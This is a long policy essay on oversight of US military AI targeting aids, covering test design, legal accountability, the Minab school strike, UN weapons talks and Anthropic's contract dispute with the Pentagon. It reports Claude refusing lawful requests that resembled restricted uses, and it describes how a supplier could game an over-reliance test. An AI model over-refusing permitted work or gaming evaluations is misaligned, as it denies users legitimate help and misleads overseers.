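These cuts affect weapons most directly. Part of the traditional testing system would suit the warehouse program poorly anyway. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, by the Washington watchdog group POGO, explains that operational testers examine weapons built to the final design and that the law keeps the manufacturer out of the tests. Keeping the supplier out is just as sensible for a decision aid. But a program whose supplier replaces the model every few months has no final design, so one large test before purchase would soon be out of date.

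Smaller, repeated tests would work better, and the rules for buying software are a better starting point for them than the rules for buying most weapons. In a December 2025 review, GAO compared Pentagon test policies with good practice in product development, which includes involving testers early, testing repeatedly and collecting feedback from users. The policies for software and urgent purchases included some of these practices, while those for major weapons and fast-track projects mostly did not.

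Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, worried that the rewrite of Directive 3000.09 would weaken testing further. On 12 June 2026, a week after President Trump signed NSPM-11, he wrote to Hegseth with concerns about any revision that speeds up fielding, "compresses" testing or limits commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. He asked six questions and gave Hegseth two weeks to reply (Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, 2026).

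Gallego mentioned decision-support systems in two questions, asking how the new directive would prevent friendly fire resulting from their targeting recommendations and what staff the Pentagon had assigned to reduce the civilian harm they might cause. His other questions concern adversaries who might manipulate hastily fielded systems, the safety of civilians in countries that host American forces, and what allies had been told. He also asked whether adversaries might try to cause accidents so that those countries would close their bases or airspace to American forces.

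The questions about decision aids go beyond the directive's current scope, but none covers how many of an aid's errors its users let through, or how many the Pentagon would tolerate, so Hegseth could answer them by listing training courses and review boards. Gallego had received no reply when he spoke to NOTUS the following week. The Senate's defence bill would require the Pentagon to share details of its AI safety testing with Congress and report incidents involving autonomous weapons. That could give senators better evidence, particularly if the test reports covered decision aids and recorded what the users did.

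### Would a threshold encourage designing to the test?

Defenders of open wording reply that once officials publish a number, suppliers and commanders will aim for it instead of for good judgment. Volkswagen's engineers did something similar when they wrote software for diesel cars that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution while the test lasted. On the road, some models emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

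A supplier could manipulate the over-reliance figure with less effort. Suppose the limit is 30 per cent and the analysts at the headquarters accept 28 of the program's 40 errors. The supplier changes the program so that it also makes 60 absurd recommendations, such as a launcher store in the middle of a lake, and the analysts reject them all. They have now accepted 28 of 100 errors. Over-reliance has fallen from 70 to 28 per cent, so the headquarters passes even though the commander still receives the same 28 wrongly identified buildings.

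Testers can catch this by also counting how many of the buildings that analysts pass on are wrong. That number stays at 28 out of 180. Limiting both kinds of error also prevents analysts from meeting the 30 per cent limit by rejecting recommendations at random. To do so, they would have to reject 70 per cent of all recommendations, including 112 of the 160 sound targets.

More careful manipulation is harder to detect. The supplier might learn which mistakes the testers use and add an on-screen warning only for those. Analysts would then catch mistakes involving bakeries in the exercise but miss those involving schools in the war. Testers can reduce the risk by keeping their cases secret, changing them each time and comparing the results with what investigators later find at real strike sites. These measures need independent staff. A fixed limit may also discourage improvement, because a headquarters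 at 29 per cent has little reason to aim for 10.

Defenders also value flexibility. Scharre considers it an important change that the 2023 directive lets testers choose the best available methods, given how fast the technology moves. Horowitz told NOTUS that he and his colleagues had drafted the directive to adapt to new technology. But a limit on results, such as the one on wrong buildings, can stay the same when the testing methods or the model change.

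Hegseth objects more broadly to anything that slows the Pentagon down. In a January speech quoted by KJZZ, he said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment". If he is right, the Pentagon should accept more mistakes in return for speed, but it could still set a lenient written limit on how many.

Suppliers can still design to the test when the standard is undefined, by building whatever reviewers usually look for. If reviewers look for a button that lets a human approve each target, the supplier will provide one. The button wouldn't necessarily prevent mistakes, since the analysts who passed along 28 wrong buildings could have pressed it every time.

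## Can anyone be held to account under an undefined standard?

Suppose a commander strikes one of those 28 wrongly identified buildings, a bakery with 12 people inside. The computer log shows which analyst pressed the button and when. To punish the analyst, a prosecutor would also have to show that the analyst should have done something else, such as open a newer image. The standard of "appropriate levels of judgment and care" doesn't settle whether the analyst was required to do that.

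Human Rights Watch and Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic reviewed Directive 3000.09 in 2023 and objected that neither version makes clear what an "appropriate level" of human judgment is. Human Rights Watch adds that neither makes clear "who will determine it". The colonel could decide, but would then be setting the test for their own conduct. If a court decides afterwards, the sergeant who launched the drone may not learn what the duty was until the trial.

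Human Rights Watch also criticises a change to the definition of an "unintended engagement", which the directive is meant to make rarer. The 2012 text covered force that damaged people or objects that operators did not intend to target. The 2023 text refers to force "against" such people or objects instead of damage to them, and adds commanders alongside operators. A Pentagon official said the aim was to broaden the definition. But an officer who mistakes a bakery for a launcher store intends to hit that building, so a reviewer could argue that the mistake falls outside the new wording.

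### What a prosecutor has to prove

A war crime is the hardest charge to prove. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilian objects, as Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* explains in its legal analysis of the Minab school strike. Someone who sincerely believed that the bakery held launchers did not intend to attack a civilian object, even if the belief was careless. Just Security concludes that even gross negligence would not normally be enough.

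A more precise checking rule would barely change this. An analyst who skips a compulsory image breaks an order but still doesn't know that the building is a bakery. A rule could matter more in a court that accepts recklessness, which means knowing of a serious risk and going ahead anyway. In 2003 the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the forces besieging Sarajevo, and held that attacking civilians "wilfully" includes attacking them recklessly. If an order warned analysts that old images often miss changes in how a building is used, a prosecutor could cite the order as evidence that they knew the risk.

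The colonel could face a charge of command responsibility, which makes superiors liable for subordinates' crimes that they failed to prevent or punish. Just Security says the superior must have known of the violation or consciously disregarded clear information about it. That is the Rome Statute's test for civilian superiors, whereas military commanders can also be liable if they "should have known". But the charge requires a crime by a subordinate, so it fails if nobody below the colonel had the intent that a war crime requires, whether or not the colonel's own duties were defined.

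American military law also punishes dereliction of duty, under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice. The prosecutor must prove that the accused had a duty, knew or reasonably should have known about it, and failed to perform it, either wilfully or through neglect. The accused need not have meant to harm civilians. Just Security considers this the more realistic charge after a targeting mistake, and much depends on how the duty is worded.

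| What the prosecutor must prove | Under an order to view an image less than a week old | Under "appropriate levels of judgment and care" |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst had a duty | The text of the order | An argument that "care" included finding a newer image |
| The analyst knew or should have known about it | A record of the briefing | Training on old images, if there was any |
| The analyst neglected it | A log with no recent image opened | Evidence of what a prudent analyst would have done |

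The prosecution's case under the vague principle is weakest on knowledge. The analyst surely knew about a general duty to be careful, but the prosecutor has to show that a person in that job should have known this duty required opening another image. If colleagues routinely approved files without doing so, the defence will call them as witnesses.

The *Manual for Courts-Martial*, which sets out the procedure and the elements of each offence, helps the prosecutor somewhat because it allows a duty to come from a unit's standard operating procedure or the customs of the service, as well as from a statute or an order. But it also excuses failures due to ineptitude, giving the example of a recruit who tries hard in rifle training but still fails to qualify. An analyst who was never taught to recognise an outdated image could make a similar defence.

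### Courts already use open standards

Defenders of open wording can reply that courts routinely hold people to account under undefined standards. In civil cases, judges and juries decide whether a driver, a surgeon or a shipowner took reasonable care, usually without a list of what that care required.

In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges ran into a gale off New Jersey, and two of the barges sank. The tugs had no working radios and missed the storm warnings. Few tug operators supplied radios then, but a federal appeals court ruled in 1932, in *The T.J. Hooper*, that the tugs were unseaworthy without them. Judge Learned Hand wrote that an entire industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

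A standard can therefore be used to hold people to account for conduct that everyone in their field considers normal. Analysts who approve targets in 20 seconds could not defend themselves merely by proving that everyone else at their headquarters did the same. They would have a much better defence if a written rule set the minimum at 20 seconds.

Military law relies on standards too. The test for neglect under Article 92 is what a reasonably prudent person would have done in similar circumstances. Another article punishes "conduct unbecoming an officer", which sounds at least as vague as "appropriate judgment". The US Supreme Court upheld that article in *Parker v. Levy* (1974), a case about an army doctor who refused to train special forces medics and urged soldiers not to fight in Vietnam. The court reasoned that military custom and earlier decisions had made the phrase clear enough for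 officers to know what to avoid.

That reasoning is less helpful for decision aids. Officers have had two centuries to learn what counts as unbecoming, but the warehouse program may get a new model every few months. A shipowner can also read the *Hooper* judgment, while most reviews of targeting decisions stay secret and never reach a court.

So the critics overstate their argument if they mean that nobody can be punished under an undefined standard. An analyst who approved a hundred targets without opening any of the files would fail almost any test of care. It is doubtful whether a failure of care could be proved against an analyst who spent four minutes on the bakery and looked at three images, all a year old.

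### When following the rule becomes a defence

The legal scholar Mark Osiel argues that a clear line may make soldiers less careful. In *Obeying Orders* (1999), he examines the common legal rule that a soldier who carries out an unlawful order escapes punishment unless the order was manifestly unlawful, as an order to shoot prisoners would be. He points out that many atrocities begin with ambiguous orders in confusing circumstances. Under that rule, a soldier can stop thinking once an order isn't blatantly criminal. Osiel would excuse a soldier's mistake about the law only if it was reasonable as well as honest, so that soldiers have to keep judging the situation they are in.

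Similarly, an analyst with a checklist could stop thinking. Suppose an order requires two independent sources and an image less than a week old. The analyst has all three, but also sees that people holding bags queue outside the door every morning, and the order has no rule about queues. If the analyst forwards the file and the people in the queue die, the completed checklist is the analyst's best possible defence.

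Drafters can weaken that defence by stating that the checks are a minimum and that a duty of care still applies once they are done. American negligence law generally works this way. A company that has met every safety regulation can still lose a case if a jury decides that a reasonable company would have done more. Under the same approach, a prosecutor could use the log to prove that a check was skipped and argue about the queue under the general standard. Convicting someone who completed every check would still be difficult, but removing the checks would not make it easier.

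Investigators can also trace a bad rule to the person who wrote it. If a general orders analysts to accept images up to five years old, and an old image leads to a strike on a bakery that opened two years ago, investigators can hold the general responsible for the order. When the standard is undefined, each analyst decides how old is too old, and the general has not signed a faulty order.

### Blaming the person who approved

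Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic raised a different accountability argument in *Mind the Gap*, their 2015 report on autonomous weapons. They warned that if a fully autonomous weapon killed civilians unlawfully, there might be nobody to punish, because the operator would not have chosen the target and the programmer would not have foreseen the attack.

A decision aid leaves no such gap, at least on paper, because somebody approved the strike. But that person may have had little chance of noticing the mistake. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, the human operator takes the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the reputation of the system and its makers. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania.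 Early accounts blamed the operators, although a control room light had led them to believe that an open valve was closed.

Criminal law tends to reach the operator rather than the company, as a later accident illustrates. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, who had been watching a television programme on her phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors had decided not to charge Uber, although federal investigators also criticised the company's safety culture. The driver could have watched the road, so she fits Elish's idea less closely than the analyst with less than a minute per file would.

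Dorsey identifies an assumption that makes this misplaced blame more likely. People often treat decision aids as mere tools, whose errors are not critical because human oversight can correct them. By that reasoning, any error that leads to a bad strike is also the overseer's failure. Dorsey thinks this view underestimates how much the tools influence the people who use them.

James Reason, a British psychologist who studied industrial accidents, recommended a substitution test for deciding whether someone deserves blame, in which investigators consider whether a similarly trained colleague would probably have made the same mistake in the same situation. Results from exercises could answer that question. The analysts in the earlier exercise accepted 28 of the program's 40 errors, so most of them would probably have approved the bakery too. Punishing the analyst who happened to get the file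 would do little to prevent the next mistake.

The people who created the situation are harder to hold to account. Under *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a 1988 Supreme Court decision, American courts largely protect military suppliers from lawsuits over designs the government approved. The commander who wanted 500 targets a day can point out that an analyst approved every one.

A written rule could shift some of the blame to commanders. If an order requires ten minutes' checking for each target, 500 targets need about 83 hours of work. A commander who assigns them all to one analyst for an eight-hour shift has made the order impossible to obey, and anyone can verify this from the roster. Without a fixed minimum, the commander can argue that the analyst should have worked faster or asked for help. Vague wording therefore makes a conviction for neglect less likely, but it makes it easier for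 a superior to blame a subordinate informally, because after a disaster another check always seems to have been appropriate.

### The school in Minab

Some facts about the strike on the school are well established. During morning classes on 28 February 2026, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. Experts matched the fragments to Tomahawk cruise missiles, and the United States is the only country in the war known to operate them. The school stood on land that was once part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which relays a Bloomberg investigation, reports that walls separated the school from the base by 2017. A satellite image from 2018 shows bright paint, a football pitch and playground markings.

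Iranian state media reported 182 dead, but in April the prosecutor in Minab gave a final figure of 156, including 120 pupils, according to DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*.

The causes are less certain, because the Pentagon has not published its inquiry. In March, The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) cited two officials on a preliminary finding that American forces had carried out the attack. Egypt Independent reports that investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, and that officials then wanted to look further into failures going back years. Almost everything publicly known about those findings comes from anonymous officials.

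By their account, the mistake began with the Defense Intelligence Agency's target record, which still listed the school as part of the base. Some intelligence analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but logged them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Central Command officers then took their coordinates from the old record. NDTV also cites a *New York Times* report that targeting officials used a seven-year-old image that did not show the school. This is odd, because a seven-year-old image would be more recent than the one showing the football pitch.

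Bloomberg's sources add that the order for a very large air assault left less time to finalise targets, and that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. No member of the Pentagon's civilian harm teams had reviewed the site, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* cites three CNN sources who said that the targeting software contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that staff ignored them for the sake of "expediency".

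### What investigators have said about AI

Accounts of the software's role have changed. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they attributed to an ordinary human mistake. By September, Bloomberg's sources were listing over-reliance on AI among the causes. They said some Central Command staff had expected Maven, Palantir's targeting system, to spot outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Work on target lists had taken minutes, when it used to take hours.

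Both accounts can be true. People failed to correct the record years before the war, and others may later have trusted software to catch the mistake. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. Nobody has published records showing what Maven displayed about the building or how long anyone looked at it.

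Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had failed. A person familiar with the matter said the company had since enabled Maven to re-check intelligence and flag inaccuracies that human reviewers may have missed. If that is right, officers were relying on a check that Palantir did not think it had to provide but could add within months. How much blame they deserve would depend a great deal on whether anyone had told them that Palantir did not consider this check its responsibility.

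### Mistake, neglect or recklessness

In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack amounting to a war crime, according to Reuters' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission described the failure to update the intelligence and confirm the target as more than negligence. In its view, the United States attacked while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object".

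Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, writes that the mission concluded that the United States "intentionally targeted a school building". This summary is easy to misread, because in the passage Reuters quotes, the mission accuses the United States of recklessness, not of knowing that it was attacking a school. The mission did reject the idea that a missile meant for the base had gone astray. The White House dismissed the mission's report.

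Just Security reached a different conclusion earlier in the year, when the public evidence pointed to an outdated database entry and nobody was known to have realised that the building was a school. It argued that such a mistake violated the law of war but fell well short of a war crime. The disagreement is partly about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime and partly about what people knew. The mission also used "reasonable grounds to believe", a much lower standard of proof than a criminal court would apply, and made its finding about a state, not a named officer.

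The warnings that CNN's sources described could narrow the gap. A general alert that some records are old is much weaker evidence than an alert on this particular file, so a prosecutor would need to know which officer saw which message. Even then, the International Criminal Court would probably have no jurisdiction, because neither the United States nor Iran has joined it.

A court-martial for dereliction would depend on the duty to verify the target. The law of war requires attackers to do "everything feasible" to confirm that a target is military, as Human Rights Watch noted in its response to the strike. American targeting doctrine is more specific. Just Security explains that it requires current data and a review of all available intelligence, so accepting an old label is not enough. The case would not need to rely on the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment" or the similar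 phrase in the AI ethics principles.

"Feasible" and "current" are standards too, but Minab doesn't look like a borderline case. The building had been in the database for years and could not move. If a fresh check took one hour per target, 25 people could have checked 1,000 targets in a 40-hour week, and officers could have started with the oldest records. A defence lawyer might reply that the order to attack left less than a week. The court would then have to consider the responsibility of whoever set the timetable.

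If anyone could have seen the result of the first missile in time to stop the later ones, the duty to take constant care would have required them to try. Just Security reports that three missiles hit the compound, and that the second struck a prayer room where the principal had moved pupils after the first. NDTV reports two missiles.

The main obstacle to a conviction is therefore likely to be finding one person who neglected their own duty. The analysts who noticed the school recorded it. The officers who chose the coordinates trusted the database, and the lawyers may have seen only the file. Article 92 covers only uniformed service members, as Just Security points out, so it would not apply to a civilian database manager, a supplier or the defense secretary.

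### Other ways to hold people responsible

Commanders can reprimand subordinates or remove them from their posts without a trial. In 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. Investigators found that personnel had unintentionally broken the rules of engagement and the law of war. The military disciplined 16 people and prosecuted none. After a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in 2021, an Air Force inquiry found mistakes but no violation of law, and the Pentagon punished nobody. The strikes differed in many ways, so comparing them can't prove that clear rules lead to discipline, but a reprimand is easier to justify when a commander can point to a broken rule.

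Elish's worry is also most serious for disciplinary action, because a reprimand needs less proof than a conviction and a senior officer often decides who gets it. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which the CIA had mistaken for a Yugoslav military supply agency, partly because of an outdated map. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. If the Pentagon punishes only the officers who entered the coordinates at Minab, everyone who kept two databases separate for years will go unpunished.

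Institutional accountability requires an organisation to explain a failure and correct its cause. Vague duties do less damage here because nobody has to find a culprit. Investigators can discover that a note about a school sat in the wrong system without deciding how much judgment was appropriate. However, The Decoder reports that when Bloomberg asked the Defense Intelligence Agency about its flawed databases and the delay in replacing them, the agency pointed only to its analysts' thorough work. A precise duty, such as keeping a recent image in every target file, would still help auditors because they could count violations, which they can't do when the duty is only to use appropriate judgment.

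Political accountability depends least on legal wording, since voters and members of Congress can remove an official without proving any offence. In September, Representative Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, introduced articles of impeachment against Hegseth. One of them, which DeCamp quotes, links the school strike to Hegseth's attempt to repeal "congressionally mandated civilian-protection requirements" and his dismantling of the staff who worked on them. Massie could have accused Hegseth of carelessness without specific requirements, but because they existed, he could also accuse him of abandoning them.

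Secrecy has been a greater obstacle to political accountability than vagueness. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* says that the Minab inquiry had been nearly complete for months when Hegseth's advisers told staff they intended to withhold the report until after the elections. Officially, the Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. Democrats then won both chambers, and Daily Caller News Foundation's *Hegseth Faces Political Reckoning After Iran War Costs Republicans Congress* reports that they were preparing investigations for January, when they will be able to issue subpoenas. The House version of the defence bill would require the Pentagon to hand over the final Minab report within 30 days of completing it, which gives officials a reason to keep calling it unfinished.

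## The concrete rules proposed for decision support and how each would work

Most of the concrete rules critics have proposed are for weapons. Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has called for binding international law on autonomous weapons. It wants to ban those whose effects the user cannot understand, predict and explain, and those that target people. It would restrict the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, and limit how long and over what area they operate and how many attacks they make. In a working paper for the August talks in Geneva, the ICRC (2026) again asked for the ban on targeting people and the restriction on targets.

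The ICRC asks for less on decision aids. Its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, from April 2025, makes 16 "preliminary" recommendations. A few are prohibitions. For example, armed forces must never build decision aids into nuclear command and control, and users must not rely on an aid's output as their only basis for a legal assessment. Others are much looser, such as the advice that armed forces consider slowing down at certain points to leave time for deliberation. None specifies a number of minutes, sources or targets. The ICRC also accepts that the form and content of measures on military AI "may vary depending on the specific use case".

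### The United Nations text

Governments in Geneva agreed a non-binding text on autonomous weapons on 5 September 2026, after three years of work. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States sought flexibility, including on human judgment.

The *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier version drafted by the group of governmental experts (GGE) on LAWS, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". To achieve this, it said states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, and make sure that someone can switch the weapon off in time. It contained no figures, so each state would have set its own.

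The final text still requires human control and judgment. But Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the text no longer mentions design and development, ethical considerations, or whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Negotiators also reordered the key phrase to "control and human judgment". According to an automatic United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the original order but accepted the change because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey said for the record that these words create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control of a weapon.

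The text does not cover the warehouse program, because it describes systems that can identify, select and engage a target, and the program cannot engage anything. The chair explained that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. On that reading, a network that connected the program to armed drones might be covered if it could attack without a person, even if the headquarters normally kept an officer in between. Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) noted with approval that the July 2024 draft also covered weapons that need "only nominal human input after activation". That wording came closest to dealing with an officer who approves everything, but it was also about weapons, and the December 2025 draft did not include it.

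A review conference in November had to decide what to do with the text, and the 128 member states gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries wanted a binding treaty, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. Any one member state could have blocked a decision. The new mandate covers only autonomous weapons, so even a successful negotiation would leave decision aids to national rules. Russia had already argued that states should decide the forms and methods of human control for themselves, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

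### Requiring a person to approve

A rule that a named person must approve every strike is easy to write and check. The software records who approved each strike, and an auditor looks for strikes with no name attached. The drafters still have to decide whether one approval may cover a list of 40 buildings, and how soon an approval expires.

The rule fails when people approve things without reviewing them. In testimony that became public in 2010, an employee of the American mortgage lender GMAC said he signed up to 10,000 foreclosure documents a month without verifying what they stated. That is about one per minute of working time. An auditor who checked only for signatures would not have detected the problem.

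In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan reviewed 41 policies that rely on human oversight. Some forbid decisions made solely by an algorithm, some require that officials remain free to overrule it, and some require "meaningful" human input. Green concluded that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the policies do harm, because officials can defend a flawed algorithm by pointing to the person who supposedly checks it. Under his proposal, an agency would have to produce evidence that an algorithm suits the task and that the planned oversight works before adopting the algorithm. The public or its representatives would then review that evidence.

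Green drew on studies of civilian decisions, and a later experiment in that field supports him. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reported in 2024 that 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy, making hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations, were as likely to follow a program that discriminated as one designed to be fair. The experiment is only an indirect test of the 41 policies. Discrimination is also hard to spot in a single application, whereas an analyst can see the date on an image. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that experienced professionals will notice what is wrong with a program's advice.

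Green's remedy would suit the headquarters. Before the colonel relied on analysts to catch the program's mistakes, somebody would have to show in an exercise that they do. That would require a limit on how many mistakes the analysts may miss.

Some rules require a second person. The European Union's AI Act, which excludes military systems, generally forbids users of remote biometric identification to act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. Suppose each analyst accepts 70 per cent of the program's errors. If two analysts worked independently, 49 per cent of the errors would get past both. If the second could see that the first had approved and went along with it 95 per cent of the time, 66.5 per cent would get through, so the second analyst would catch very little. The rule therefore has to keep the first answer hidden from the second analyst. Even then, the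 same blurred image may mislead both, in which case more than 49 per cent of the errors could get through.

### Minimum times and daily caps

An order could require at least ten minutes' review for each target, or it could cap the number of targets that one analyst, or the whole headquarters, may pass on in a day. A minimum review time also limits each analyst's output, since someone who must spend ten minutes on each target can finish at most 48 in an eight-hour shift.

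Software can enforce a minimum review time by disabling the approval button until the time is up, but it can't make the analyst think. An analyst might open six files at once so that the timers run together, or read one file for two minutes and then take a break. An auditor can catch the first trick by looking for overlapping times in the log, but the second is almost impossible to detect.

The timing of the delay may also matter. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals with the help of AI advice that was sometimes wrong. Some had to wait before the advice appeared, ask for it, or give their own answer first. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation, though people liked the most effective ones least. A timer that starts when the program's box is already on the screen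 might do less good, because the analyst has seen the program's answer.

A fixed minimum review time is wrong for some targets. Ten minutes is too long when a launcher is about to fire, and perhaps much too short for a building where 40 families live. The minimum can also become the usual time, so that analysts who used to spend half an hour on a hard file begin stopping at ten minutes.

A cap can limit the total amount of destruction, which no rule about individual targets can do. But if the program proposes 500 buildings and analysts may forward only 48, somebody at the headquarters has to decide which files they open. The obvious way is to start with the highest scores, in which case the program's ranking determines which buildings anyone examines. A cap is also easy to evade, for example by counting a compound of nine buildings as one target. And in a real offensive, a commander may face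 100 lawful and urgent targets in a day, and would be right to resent a limit of 48.

The ICRC calls its version of this idea "tactical patience". Its recommendation leaves the length of any pause to the armed forces.

### An independent second source

The order requiring two independent sources does not define "independent". Drafters could specify that the second source must not come from the same sensor as the first, repeat the same earlier report or pass through the same program. The file would have to list where each piece of information came from, and an auditor could pick a few files and trace their sources.

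Suppose the program proposes 200 buildings, of which 40 are wrong. A second source confirms nine in ten of the right ones and two in ten of the wrong ones. Analysts would pass on 144 right targets and eight wrong ones, so about 5 per cent of the list would be wrong instead of 20 per cent. They would also leave out 16 real launcher stores that the second source failed to confirm.

Now suppose that for 20 of the 40 wrong buildings, the second source relies on the same evidence as the program and repeats its mistake. It then confirms all 20 of those and four of the other 20. The list contains 24 wrong buildings, about 14 per cent of the total, and every file shows the two sources that the order requires.

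Intelligence officers use the term "circular reporting" for cases where one agency passes a claim to another, which rewrites it without naming the origin, and a third agency then receives what looks like confirmation. A chain of programs can produce the same false confirmation. The ICRC's recommendation is wider than a two-source rule because it requires users to check an output against all other information reasonably available. That wording makes an analyst less likely to stop after one convenient confirmation, but "reasonably available" is itself a standard rather than a concrete rule.

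### Written reasons and logs

A headquarters could require the analyst to write a sentence or two explaining why they think the building stores launchers and what evidence might show otherwise. The software could also record which images the analyst opened, for how long, what score the program gave and which version of the model produced it.

Written reasons help only if somebody reads them. With 50 targets a day, an officer who checked one file in ten would read five, which is feasible. If nobody reads them, analysts will soon paste the same sentence into every file, and a language model can now write a different, plausible one for each. To check for this, a reviewer could ask an analyst to explain a decision from that morning without looking at the file.

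Logs have the opposite weakness, as they are accurate but leave out the reasoning. A log can show that an analyst opened an image for 40 seconds but not whether the analyst noticed the football pitch in it. A log of button presses also makes it easy to blame whoever pressed the button. Recording who set the day's quota and who chose the score threshold as well would make the log fairer.

The ICRC wants users to review operations that involved a decision aid, including how people responded to its output. It also wants a process for suspending an aid that proves unreliable until developers have fixed and re-tested it. Neither is possible without logs. At the United Nations talks, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) objected that the December 2025 draft had dropped an earlier requirement for weapons' effects to be traceable and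 explainable to those responsible for them. States did not restore it. An army could still require its own staff to keep logs, and this would reveal nothing to an enemy.

### Banned uses and the Anthropic dispute

A ban doesn't depend on how well people check a program's recommendations. If a headquarters may not use the program to propose individual people as targets, its analysts have no such proposals to check, so it doesn't matter whether they are tired. An auditor can look for these proposals in the program's output, and a supplier can build the program so that it can't make them. The ICRC's proposed bans include using a decision aid to generate recommendations that feed directly into weapons that target people autonomously.

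A ban can cover too little or too much. A program barred from proposing people as targets could still propose the house where someone sleeps. A ban can also outlast the reason for it, or block a harmless use, such as checking whether a person on a target list is really an aid worker.

Anthropic's contract dispute with the Pentagon is the best-documented test of such limits. The Pentagon wanted to be able to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but the company refused to drop its bans on using it for mass domestic surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons.

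According to PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a commentary that favours the Pentagon, Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough to select and engage targets without human involvement, and that large-scale AI surveillance could threaten Americans' privacy. Pentagon officials argued that commanders could not be certain Claude would perform a lawful task when they needed it, but they did not accuse the company of sabotage. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the government's evidence, which included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Anthropic had also asserted that a possible operation would break its terms of use. Officials feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation.

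Some of these refusals had little to do with the two restrictions. PJ Media mentions requests about threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence, none of which sounds like mass surveillance or an autonomous weapon. A model trained to avoid harmful requests may refuse lawful ones that look similar, much as a badly drafted rule covers cases it shouldn't. Anthropic later built a version for national security customers that handled more of this work. That may have reduced the refusals, but it could not settle the dispute over the restrictions.

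On 3 March 2026 Hegseth barred Anthropic's products from the department's supply chain under two laws, and the company challenged him in two courts. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that he had acted unlawfully under the first law, which concerns adversaries who might sabotage government systems, because the ban was not adequately justified. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under the second law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing work the department considered authorised. The majority held that the company's intentions were irrelevant, though ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes it as having "no reason to doubt" that they were noble. The dissenting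 judge, Karen Henderson, thought the second law also required malicious intent.

Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

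The courts have been deciding what Congress allowed Hegseth to do, so neither ruling settles whether the restrictions were wise. The dispute still shows how fixed limits worked in practice. They were clear enough for both sides to know months in advance that they disagreed, which would have been much less likely if the contract had asked for "appropriate" use. But they bound the Pentagon only as long as it wanted Claude, since it could remove the model and look for a supplier with fewer conditions. A limit in a contract is therefore weaker than one in law, particularly when the customer has several possible suppliers.

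The restrictions would not have helped anyone in the warehouse either, because a ban on fully autonomous weapons still allows strikes that a person approves.

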